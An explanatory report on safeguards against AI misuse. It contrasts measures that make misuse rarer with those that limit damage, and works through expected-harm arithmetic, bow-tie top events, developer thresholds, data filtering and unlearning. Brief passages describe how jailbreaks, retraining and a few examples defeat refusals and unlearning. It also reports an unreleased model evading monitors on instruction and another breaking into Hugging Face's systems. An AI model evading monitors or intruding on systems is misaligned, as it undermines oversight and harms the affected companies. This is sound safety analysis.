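# Safeguards against AI misuse that limit the damage and safeguards that make misuse less likely

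## The two kinds of safeguard and how to tell them apart

Safeguards against AI misuse are measures that developers, governments and others take to reduce the harm people do with AI systems. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, check who its customers are, or watch for suspicious use. A health service can stockpile treatments for a disease that someone might spread with a model's help. Some of these measures make harmful misuse rarer, while others reduce the damage but leave misuse about as frequent. Most of the evidence on how well either kind works comes from two fields, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

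The distinction comes from the economics of insurance. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, used "self-protection" for effort that lowers the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for effort that lowers its size. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, give the example of a homeowner. She can install an alarm, which makes a burglary less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if one happens anyway, or buy a safe, which limits the loss without keeping burglars out. Self-insurance doesn't involve an insurance company, but the name fits because money spent beforehand makes the bad outcome less severe, as an insurance policy would.

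For AI, a *likelihood-reducing safeguard* makes a stated event less frequent by cutting the number of attempts or their chance of success. A *severity-capping safeguard* reduces the harm done once the stated event has happened. Here "capping" loosely covers any reduction in harm, including one that sets no absolute ceiling. Both definitions depend on the stated event, and people who disagree about how to label a safeguard often have different events in mind.

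Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define *misuse* as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that people will dispute what counts as harmful, and they keep to fairly clear cases. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a model that is being misused may be doing exactly what its user asked, so making it follow instructions more faithfully does not prevent misuse.

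*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they already have. A model that correctly answers a dangerous question gives no uplift to someone who would soon have found the same answer in a textbook. Any claim of uplift therefore needs a defined baseline, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also requires.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train models to resist jailbreaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates that training as effective but not yet robust. *Open weights* are model files that a developer publishes for download, so anyone can run and modify the model without the developer's controls. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a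 few lines of code.

### Attempts, success and harm

The expected harm from misuse is a product of three numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it, for any one route to misuse, as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm of a success, in whatever unit suits the field. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk in the same way, into how often someone sets a sequence of events going, how probable it is that the sequence runs to its end, and how much harm results.

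Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at some AI-assisted fraud, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5 million. Expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. Likelihood-reducing safeguards reduce N, the number of attempts, or P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Identity checks that deter half the criminals cut N to 100, and refusals that defeat half of the attempts that would have worked cut P to 0.01. Severity-capping safeguards reduce h, the harm per success. If banks freeze transfers fast enough to save half the money, h falls to $2.5 million. Any one of these measures cuts expected harm to $10 million a year, but identity checks or refusals leave about two losses of $5 million a year, while fast freezes leave about four of $2.5 million.

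P usually depends on several steps in sequence. If an attack needs three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, each given that the earlier ones worked, then P is their product, 2%, and a safeguard that halves the chance of any one step halves P. Anterola and colleagues treat most of a computer intrusion this way but make an exception for the break-in, because an attacker can get in through either a deceptive email or a software flaw. If each of those works 30% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A safeguard that blocks every deceptive email still leaves a 30% chance of getting in through the software flaw, so it removes less than half of the attacker's chance of breaking in.

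Adjusting one factor can also change the others. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, studied how one target's precautions affect other targets. A building that becomes harder to attack may send the attackers next door, so N falls for the first building and rises for its neighbour. Something similar could happen when one AI company tightens its checks and the customers most intent on misuse move to a rival or to a model with open weights. An analyst has to count attempts by every route before claiming that N fell.

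The average harm per successful misuse can also mislead. Take 90 amateurs, each with a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, and 10 experts, each with a 10% chance of doing $50 million. The amateurs account for $0.9 million of expected harm and the experts for $50 million. An identity check that stops every amateur and no expert removes the $0.9 million. The average harm per success still rises from about $27 million to $50 million, because only the experts are left, and this could be misread as the check making misuse more severe. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error by working out the product for each route separately, subtracting what the harm would have been without AI, and adding up the differences.

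AI assistance can raise any of the three factors, and the published models differ in which ones they allow to change. In the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, attempts and success rates can rise, but the harm of each success is fixed. For open weights, they apply a single multiplier to the product of all three factors. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a developer's own service and can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the files, retrain the model and remove its safety layers. This is a reasonable shortcut for estimating total harm, but it doesn't show whether the extra harm comes from more attempts, a higher success rate or more harm per success, which someone choosing a safeguard would want to know.

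### Choosing the top event

Safety engineers sort precautions with a diagram called a bow tie, which spread through the oil and chemical industries as a way to manage major accidents. The *top event*, the moment at which people lose control of a hazard, is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The handbook *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, by CCPS / EI, two engineering bodies for process safety and energy, calls measures on the left "prevention barriers" because they stop a cause from producing the top event. It calls measures on the right "mitigation barriers", which reduce the consequences after the top event has occurred.

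The bowtie method has no rule for choosing the event in the middle, called the top event. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Bowtie* (2022) states that there is no agreed definition of a good top event, that analysts may choose any event, and that different users may get different results.

A single chain of events shows how much depends on the choice. Someone makes a harmful request to a model, gets a useful answer, builds a working weapon, attacks with it, and starts an epidemic. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and only epidemics do any harm in this example. Suppose there are 1,000 such requests a year, one in ten gets a useful answer, one useful answer in a hundred leads to a working weapon, half of the weapons are used in an attack, and one attack in five starts an epidemic costing $10 billion. Now suppose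 that companies that make DNA to order start screening their customers, and that this halves the share of useful answers that lead to working weapons.

| Event in the middle | Times a year, before → after screening | Average harm each time, before → after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1,000 → 1,000 | $1 million → $0.5 million |
| Useful answer | 100 → 100 | $10 million → $5 million |
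| Working weapon | 1 → 0.5 | $1 billion → $1 billion |
| Attack | 0.5 → 0.25 | $2 billion → $2 billion |
| Epidemic | 0.1 → 0.05 | $10 billion → $10 billion |

The figures in every row multiply to $1 billion a year before screening and $500 million after it. The screening is the same in all five rows, but it counts as damage limitation in the upper two, where requests and answers are as common as ever and each does half the harm on average. In the lower three it counts as prevention. The classification depends on which event is chosen, because steps before that event affect P, the chance of success, and steps after it affect h, the average harm. Only measures at the far ends of the chain are classified the same way whichever of these events is chosen. A treatment that halves the toll of an epidemic, for example, limits damage in all five rows.

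Writers on AI who borrow the diagram can easily mislabel safeguards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the example of an AI that provides information on making bioweapons. It lists filtering the training data and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as preventive barriers, and customer identity checks and the censoring of outputs as reactive ones. But an identity check turns a customer away before they can ask, and an output filter blocks the answer before it reaches anyone. Both are therefore preventive if the central event is the AI providing the information. They are reactive only if the central event comes earlier, such as the company finishing a model capable of providing it.

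Other work on AI has put different events in the middle of the bow tie. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests a model copying itself during or after training, or users getting around a service's usage limits. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked people who build AI agents to pick a risk they had tried to reduce and draw the bow tie around it. A control that one developer classed as preventive could therefore appear in another's diagram as one that limits the damage.

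Some choices of top event are still better than others. *Chapter 14 Annex D*, from Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, recommends a point when control has been lost but the accident has not yet happened, such as an engine failure rather than a crash. By that advice, an epidemic is a poor top event because it is the accident itself. A harmful request comes too early, because a developer whose model refuses it hasn't lost control of anything.

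From here on, unless otherwise stated, the top event is harmful use of the model, meaning that a person with a harmful aim gets a model to help with it. A useful answer counts even if it leads to nothing, in which case the harm is zero, but a refused request does not count. This event is the second row of the table, and it is practical because it applies to cyberattacks as readily as to weapons.

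Once the event is defined, a safeguard can be classified by whether it changes how often the event happens or how harm is distributed once it has. Across all the harmful uses of a model in a year, a safeguard that reduces likelihood would leave fewer cases, with the remaining ones much as they were. One that caps severity would leave the number of cases the same but change the harm that followed from them. The comparison has to match amateurs with amateurs and experts with experts, or the identity check in the earlier example will seem to have made things worse.

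Training a model to refuse makes misuse less likely, and so does an output filter. DNA screening limits the damage, even though it stops people from getting a weapon, because it acts after the model has already helped them. Red teaming does neither on its own, but it starts to make misuse less likely when the developer fixes the problems the testers found. Similarly, DASA does not accept a fire detector as an effective control unless something also puts the fire out.

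The best-known classification of measures against AI misuse fits this scheme imperfectly. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three places to intervene. Society can modify the capabilities that an actor needs, mitigate the harm as it spreads, or respond afterwards. Most measures on capabilities come before the default top event, but some come after it. Capabilities in their sense include non-AI inputs, such as the ingredients of a toxin, and an attacker may well look for those after the model has supplied the design. In that case, controls on ingredients limit the damage from a harmful use that has already happened. Punishment belongs to the last stage of the chain and does little for the victims of the crime, but it may discourage the next offender and so lower next year's N.

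Engineers disagree about how far to trust the bow tie. ICAO lists as one of its weaknesses that it treats accidents as linear, which conflicts with current thinking about complex systems. CCPS / EI reply that the diagram assumes nothing about how causes interact. The disagreement hardly affects how safeguards are sorted, but it matters a good deal to anyone who judges safety by counting the barriers in a diagram, because barriers often depend on each other. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Recovery controls* gives the example of a vehicle fire, where an extinguisher is of little use unless the driver has noticed the smoke. Similarly, banning a user from an AI service depends on identity checks, because without them the user can open another account.

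### Three ways of reducing severity

Some measures on the right of the diagram make a consequence less likely, and others make it less severe. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives the example of a driver losing control on a motorway, where anti-lock brakes make harm to other road users less likely and an airbag makes a crash less deadly. Primatech, a consultancy, contrasts a blast wall, which prevents a consequence, with a deluge system, which drenches a fire and reduces the consequence. For AI misuse, it helps to separate three effects.

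A *hard cap* sets a maximum on the harm. If a bank lets an AI agent move no more than $10,000 a day, even a skilled thief who takes over the agent cannot steal more than that in a day. A *proportional cut* reduces the harm by some fraction in both small and large cases, as a treatment might by saving half of those who fall ill. *Removal of the worst class of outcome* prevents the worst kind of harm but leaves other kinds possible. A factory that keeps its emergency shut-off physically separate from its computer network can still lose its data to an intruder, but the intruder cannot use the network to disable the shut-off and cause an explosion.

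The three affect the same set of cases very differently. Suppose that out of 100 harmful uses, 90 cause $1 million of harm each, nine cause $100 million each and one causes $10 billion. The average harm is about $110 million per use, and the worst case accounts for $100 million of that.

| Measure | Average harm per harmful use | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $109.9 million | $10 billion |
| Hard cap at $1 billion | $19.9 million | $1 billion |
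| Proportional cut of one half | about $55 million | $5 billion |
| Worst class removed, so that the case ends at $100 million | $10.9 million | $100 million |

Removal does best in this table partly because the table lists every possible outcome. If a disaster that nobody had listed occurred, a true cap would still limit the damage to $1 billion, but removing a foreseen outcome would not help. The proportional cut looks weaker, but it is the only measure that helps in the 90 small cases.

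True caps are rare because people find ways round limits. Anderljung and Hazell mention limiting how fast a customer may use an image generator as a way to prevent large-scale abuse. Such a limit caps what one account can produce, but a person with ten accounts has ten times the allowance. Caps can also fail. If the $1 billion cap in the table fails one time in ten, the average harm rises from $19.9 million to $28.9 million, still far below the starting point, but the worst case is again $10 billion. Because such a cap makes a $10 billion disaster ten times rarer, it is a likelihood-reducing safeguard for anyone whose top event is that disaster.

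### Measures that do both jobs

Courbage, Rey and Treich observe in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economic literature, that many precautions change both the probability and the size of a loss. Their example is good brakes, which prevent some accidents and make others less severe. Lee (1998) analysed such measures as a separate category in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection*, because economists had discussed the two effects separately even though people often get both from one purchase.

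In AI, traceable output may belong in this category. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a company could keep a database of the text its model produces, or give the text a statistical watermark, so that police with a warrant could trace it to its source. A fraudster who knows this may decide not to try, which lowers N. If the fraudster goes ahead, investigators may find the account sooner and stop the campaign while it is small, which lowers h. Neither effect is certain. Anderljung and Hazell warn that paraphrasing the text with a second system might defeat a watermark.

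When a safeguard both makes misuse less likely and limits the damage, an analyst can estimate the two effects separately and multiply the fractions that remain. If traceability cut the number of harmful uses by 30% and the harm from each by 40%, expected harm would fall to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42% of its old level. That is a 58% reduction, whereas adding the percentages would wrongly give 70%. An analyst who attributed the whole 58% to lower likelihood would get the yearly average right but would predict far too few incidents and too much harm from each.

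Lohse and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes hard to classify an effort as one kind or the other, but they model the two kinds separately because the two behave so differently in theory. In their model, a more risk-averse society should always spend more on making losses smaller, but not necessarily on making them less likely.

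## Capability thresholds and uplift limits

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model crosses one threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A threshold is a decision rule, so it lowers risk only if the developer acts when a model crosses it, such as by withholding the model, removing the dangerous ability, or putting filters around the model.

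These responses can make misuse less likely or limit its damage. Filters and refusals make harmful use rarer. An *uplift limit* restricts what a model can contribute to a harmful task, whoever is using it. Depending on which ability it restricts, it may make harmful use rarer or make each harmful use less damaging. OpenAI's list of arguments a team could make for releasing a dangerous model includes both kinds. The team might argue that malicious users cannot get the ability out of the model, or that nobody with access would use it to cause severe harm. It might also argue that monitors will catch a malicious user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, which is largely a claim about severity. At its highest level for biology, the company adds work on pandemic preparedness, which would limit the damage without changing the model.

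To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower evidence such as laboratory studies. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will later get out of the model. The committee weighs all the evidence to reach a judgement, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

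### How much harm each threshold is about

Lawmakers and companies have set very different harm thresholds, and California's is among the lowest. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the listed kinds of harm, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs closely seems to fall outside the definition. The law sets no capability threshold itself but requires the largest developers to publish theirs.

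New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

OpenAI starts from a much higher level of harm. It counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it sets two thresholds for capabilities that could lead to such harm. A model is *High* if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it presents a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". In biology, a High model can help a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to make a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. A Critical model can enable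 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process for a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

The misuse thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, are similar but cover only chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for *non-novel* weapons production is met when a model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for *novel* weapons production is met when a model can substitute for scarce experts, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised the novel threshold that May to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

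The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets its threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons at help for low- to medium-resourced actors that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines how likely the harm is with how large it is, so a model could reach the threshold by making a known kind of attack more common or a rare one worse.

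| Line | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| New York, critical harm (bill of June 2025) | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
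| OpenAI, Critical in biology | Possibly millions of deaths |

An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The companies handle this difference in separate documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and covers the statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* plays a similar role, with its own risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A model below a company's headline threshold may therefore still be dangerous enough to matter legally.

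### What happened when a model reached the top rung

OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real test on August 7, 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an unreleased model called Astra. A model is Critical in this field if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

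In this case, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only some of its work, including internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models it meant to deploy, while the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Part of the reason was a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale training continued.

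On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and set out what safeguards for such a model had to achieve. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI left the dangerous ability in place and strengthened the safeguards around it. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model responded more cautiously to accounts that looked risky. OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. Most of these measures make harmful use less likely. Monitoring could also limit damage by interrupting an attack partway, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to.

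A threshold can therefore trigger a lot of activity without establishing how much safety is enough. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company itself judges whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said early on that the kinds of safeguard against misuse looked reasonable, but that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The Astra release settled that question for one model but did not set a general rule.

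A new rule was supposed to follow. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In mid-November it was still rating new models on the old scale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report that both GPT-6.2 models were Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

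### More attackers or worse attacks

The two OpenAI levels roughly follow a distinction that Jonas Sandbrink drew in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) between language models and biological design tools. Language models can answer questions and coach someone through laboratory work, which mainly lowers barriers so that more people can do harm of a kind already known. Biological design tools are specialised systems that help design proteins or other biological agents. They mainly help people who are already skilled, and might raise what Sandbrink calls the ceiling of harm by letting these people make pathogens much worse than anything seen so far.

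An invented example shows why the distinction matters for safeguards. Suppose that without AI there are two attempts a year at a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack costs $10 billion. One AI system makes attempts ten times as common. Another does not change the number of attempts but makes a successful attack a hundred times as costly.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Harm of a success | Expected harm a year |
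|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| More attackers | 20 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Higher ceiling | 2 | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Both | 20 | $1 trillion | $200 billion |

An uplift limit that undoes the first change, wider access, reduces expected harm by $1.8 billion a year if the ceiling has not risen. It makes misuse less likely but leaves the worst attack the same size. A limit that undoes the second change, the higher ceiling, caps severity by bringing the worst attack back down from $1 trillion to $10 billion. The bottom row shows the case that worried Sandbrink most, in which the two kinds of tool converge and the worst weapons become widely accessible. In that case, limiting the ceiling alone cuts expected harm to $2 billion, while limiting access alone cuts it only to $20 billion.

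The figures favour ceiling limits because the example assumes that the ceiling rises more than the number of attackers does. If AI instead multiplied attempts a thousandfold and barely changed the worst pathogen, the ranking would reverse. More attackers cannot make a single attack worse than $10 billion in the second row, but they can make a year worse, because the chance of two or more successes rises from 0.01% to about 1.7%. A health service that could cope with one outbreak might not cope with two.

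A stronger objection is that one person's ceiling of harm can differ from the world's. A novice who could never have made a weapon, and who now makes a known one, has a much higher personal ceiling than before. If this novice uses a model that can help with crude poisons but not with pathogens, the misuse still happens but does less harm than it would have with a more capable model. By the definitions used here, that limit reduces the severity of this person's misuse. It does not lower the worst outcome in the world, because experts could already make known pathogens. Sandbrink's distinction is about the worldwide ceiling, which is the one that matters to a government planning for the largest disaster it might face.

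OpenAI's thresholds fit the distinction between likelihood and damage well but not perfectly. The company describes the risk at High in biology as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known threats, and the risk at Critical as the spread of an ability to create new ones. But a model also counts as Critical if it can complete the whole production of a regulated agent without human help, even if the agent is a known one. Automating the production of a known threat increases the number of possible attackers more than it increases the maximum damage of an attack. In cyber, a Critical model could likewise produce new kinds of attack, or find flaws in so many systems that ordinary attacks become far more common.

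The two thresholds also lead to different plans. For known weapons, Anthropic relies on filters, access controls and security. For novel weapons, it extends protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. It also undertakes to identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them early. This is sensible because a single failure with novel weapons could do enormous damage, and a company that only lowers the chance of failure is unprepared when one occurs.

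### Taking the ability out

The most direct way to limit uplift is to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filter had two main stages. A list of suspicious terms flagged documents that might relate to biological threats, and a trained classifier then judged those documents more carefully so that ordinary biology could stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team then trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and compared them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

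The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, but the team measured no drop on unrelated tests. The filtering also held up when the researchers tried to teach the missing material back, using up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text. The filtered models resisted this retraining for more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training. Earlier methods had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

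The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would, because they could reason about facts they hadn't learned in training. Filtering might therefore be a real limit on a chatbot with no internet access, but it deprives an agent that can search the web only of information the agent cannot find.

Caution is also needed because the questions were only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and answering them is not enough to make a weapon. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data. The tests also missed some of the harm to useful work. They showed that unrelated abilities survived, but a vaccine researcher wants closely related ones, which the filter is designed to weaken.

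*Unlearning* is meant to get the same result after training, which is far cheaper for a company that already has a model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also proposed RMU, a method designed to scramble the model's internal activity on hazardous text and leave it unchanged on harmless text. The edited models scored close to guessing on the dangerous questions in biology and cybersecurity while keeping most of their general ability.

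*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that further training on ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the knowledge RMU had supposedly removed. Because those examples contained no weapons information, the knowledge must still have been in the model, and RMU had only blocked access to it. An unlearned model may be harder to misuse through a company's own service, where customers cannot retrain it at will, but unlearning is a poor basis for claiming that the model cannot do something.

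This matters most once the weights are public, because most safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

| Safeguard | After anyone can download the model |
|---|---|
| Identity checks, output filters, monitoring and bans | Gone, because they run on the developer's own service |
| Refusal training | Users can train it away cheaply |
| Unlearning with RMU | Ten unrelated examples undo most of it |
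| Filtered training data | Held for up to 10,000 steps of retraining, but not against information in the prompt |
| Defences outside the model, such as vaccines | Unaffected |

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same access as if the developer had published them. For this reason, Anthropic wants developers to argue that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and company plans include encryption and other security measures alongside filters.

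### Arguments that a model is not able to do harm

Some models need no uplift limit because they are not capable enough to be dangerous. Until 2025, this was the main argument for releasing them. In April of that year, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to end soon.

The most careful version of the argument came with OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model as a well-equipped attacker would after downloading the weights. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges in which a program must break into a system to find hidden text. Even after this training,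 gpt-oss did less well than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much.

OpenAI argues that attackers will retrain the model, so the test must include retraining. The retrained model is weaker than o3, which is below High, so it is below High too. Testing the worsened version improved on testing the model as shipped, and it supports the release far better than a high refusal rate would have, because refusals do not survive retraining. But later attackers may have better data, tools and training methods than OpenAI's team had in 2025, and OpenAI cannot call the weights back. The comparison with o3 was also dated, because OpenAI was already moving past that level of ability. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss, and OpenAI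 treated its reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this version could help a novice cause severe harm, but it no longer wanted to rely on the claim that it could not.

In cybersecurity, the argument lasted a little longer. In July 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because, although it could find flaws and produce pieces of attacks, it had failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Within two months, that argument no longer held for Astra, which scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and it also found and used two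 unreported flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

Nothing suggests that the July finding was wrong about GPT-5.6. But a finding of inability applies to one model, with the tools people have at the time, so a developer has to establish it again for each new model. This gets harder as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for a different ability, automating AI research, was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI can no longer rely on inability as a defence for its strongest models at the High level in biology or cyber, or at the Critical level in cyber. Inability may be a perfectly good defence for small models, or for models in fields where AI is still weak.

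### Whether an uplift limit is really a cap

An uplift limit caps the harm a model adds, not the total harm its users can cause. Even if the limit works perfectly, an expert who could cause $10 billion of harm without AI can still cause that much. Similarly, a model's inability to design a pandemic pathogen does not rule out a user causing a pandemic worse than natural ones. The limit is valuable if the model would have raised the expert's potential harm to $1 trillion, but the remaining maximum depends on what people can do without the model and may already be very high.

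The limit can also fail because the developer underestimated the model's abilities. In its review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. Attackers would use both techniques, and they can keep looking for others for as long as the model is available.

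Misjudging what a model can do causes a different pattern of failure from that of an ordinary cap. Suppose that 20 harmful uses in a year would each exceed the damage limit if nothing prevented them. If a limit on bank transfers fails one time in ten, independently each time, about two of the 20 get through, and it is very unlikely that they all do. If there is instead a one in ten chance that the developer misjudged the model's capabilities, the average is still two, but there is a 90% chance that none get through and a 10% chance that all 20 do, because the mistake applies to every copy of the model. The developer may see a long run of good results before discovering that the limit never existed, and if the weights are public, it is too late to withdraw them.

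Other tools can supply capabilities that a model lacks. A language model that cannot design pathogens might still coach someone through laboratory work while a specialised tool handles the design, and neither would look alarming when tested alone. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use threat information when someone gave it to them. A developer that wants to claim a limit on uplift has to test the model together with the search engines, design software and rival models that an attacker could combine it with, and repeat the tests when those tools improve.

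Removing a dangerous ability from one company's model prevents much less harm if another company releases a model that has it. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements in that situation if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps more protection than the other developer. Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it cannot commit to industry-wide measures alone. Under both policies, the strength of a limit depends partly on what competitors release. The fixed baselines in the thresholds can obscure this. A model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 is rated High even if five other models already do the same, so the rating reflects the model's ability and not how much harm removing that ability would prevent.

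The last difficulty is that the same ability can be used for both small and large harms. In 2017 criminals used EternalBlue, a leaked attack on Windows, to put cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, which was a nuisance for most victims. Attackers also used EternalBlue in NotPetya, malware that shut down companies around the world. Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, estimated that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. Breaking into each machine took much the same skill in both cases. The harm differed because of how the malware spread, what it did to the machines and whose machines they were. A developer could not have removed the ability to cause the larger harm without also removing the ability to cause the smaller one, and removing both would have hurt the defenders who need to find such flaws before attackers do.

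Biology offers somewhat better places to set a limit. The knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous is narrower than biology as a whole, and most users never ask for it, so a developer can filter it out with a tolerable loss of usefulness. If the filtering removes the ability to make something worse than known pathogens, and other tools do not restore it, the limit prevents the worst class of outcome. In cyber, commercial incentives favor adding dangerous capabilities instead. In November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it trained specifically to find exploitable flaws and offers to trusted defenders.

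## Refusals, classifiers and access checks

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability in a model, as OpenAI did with Astra, has to control who can use it and for what. This is practical only with a hosted model, which customers reach through the developer's own computers, because the developer can then inspect each request and answer.

### How a request gets blocked

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. A customer logs in under a verified identity and sends a request. A smaller AI system called an *input classifier* reads the request first, and blocks and logs it if it looks harmful. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which may refuse to answer. If the model does answer, an *output classifier* reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer.

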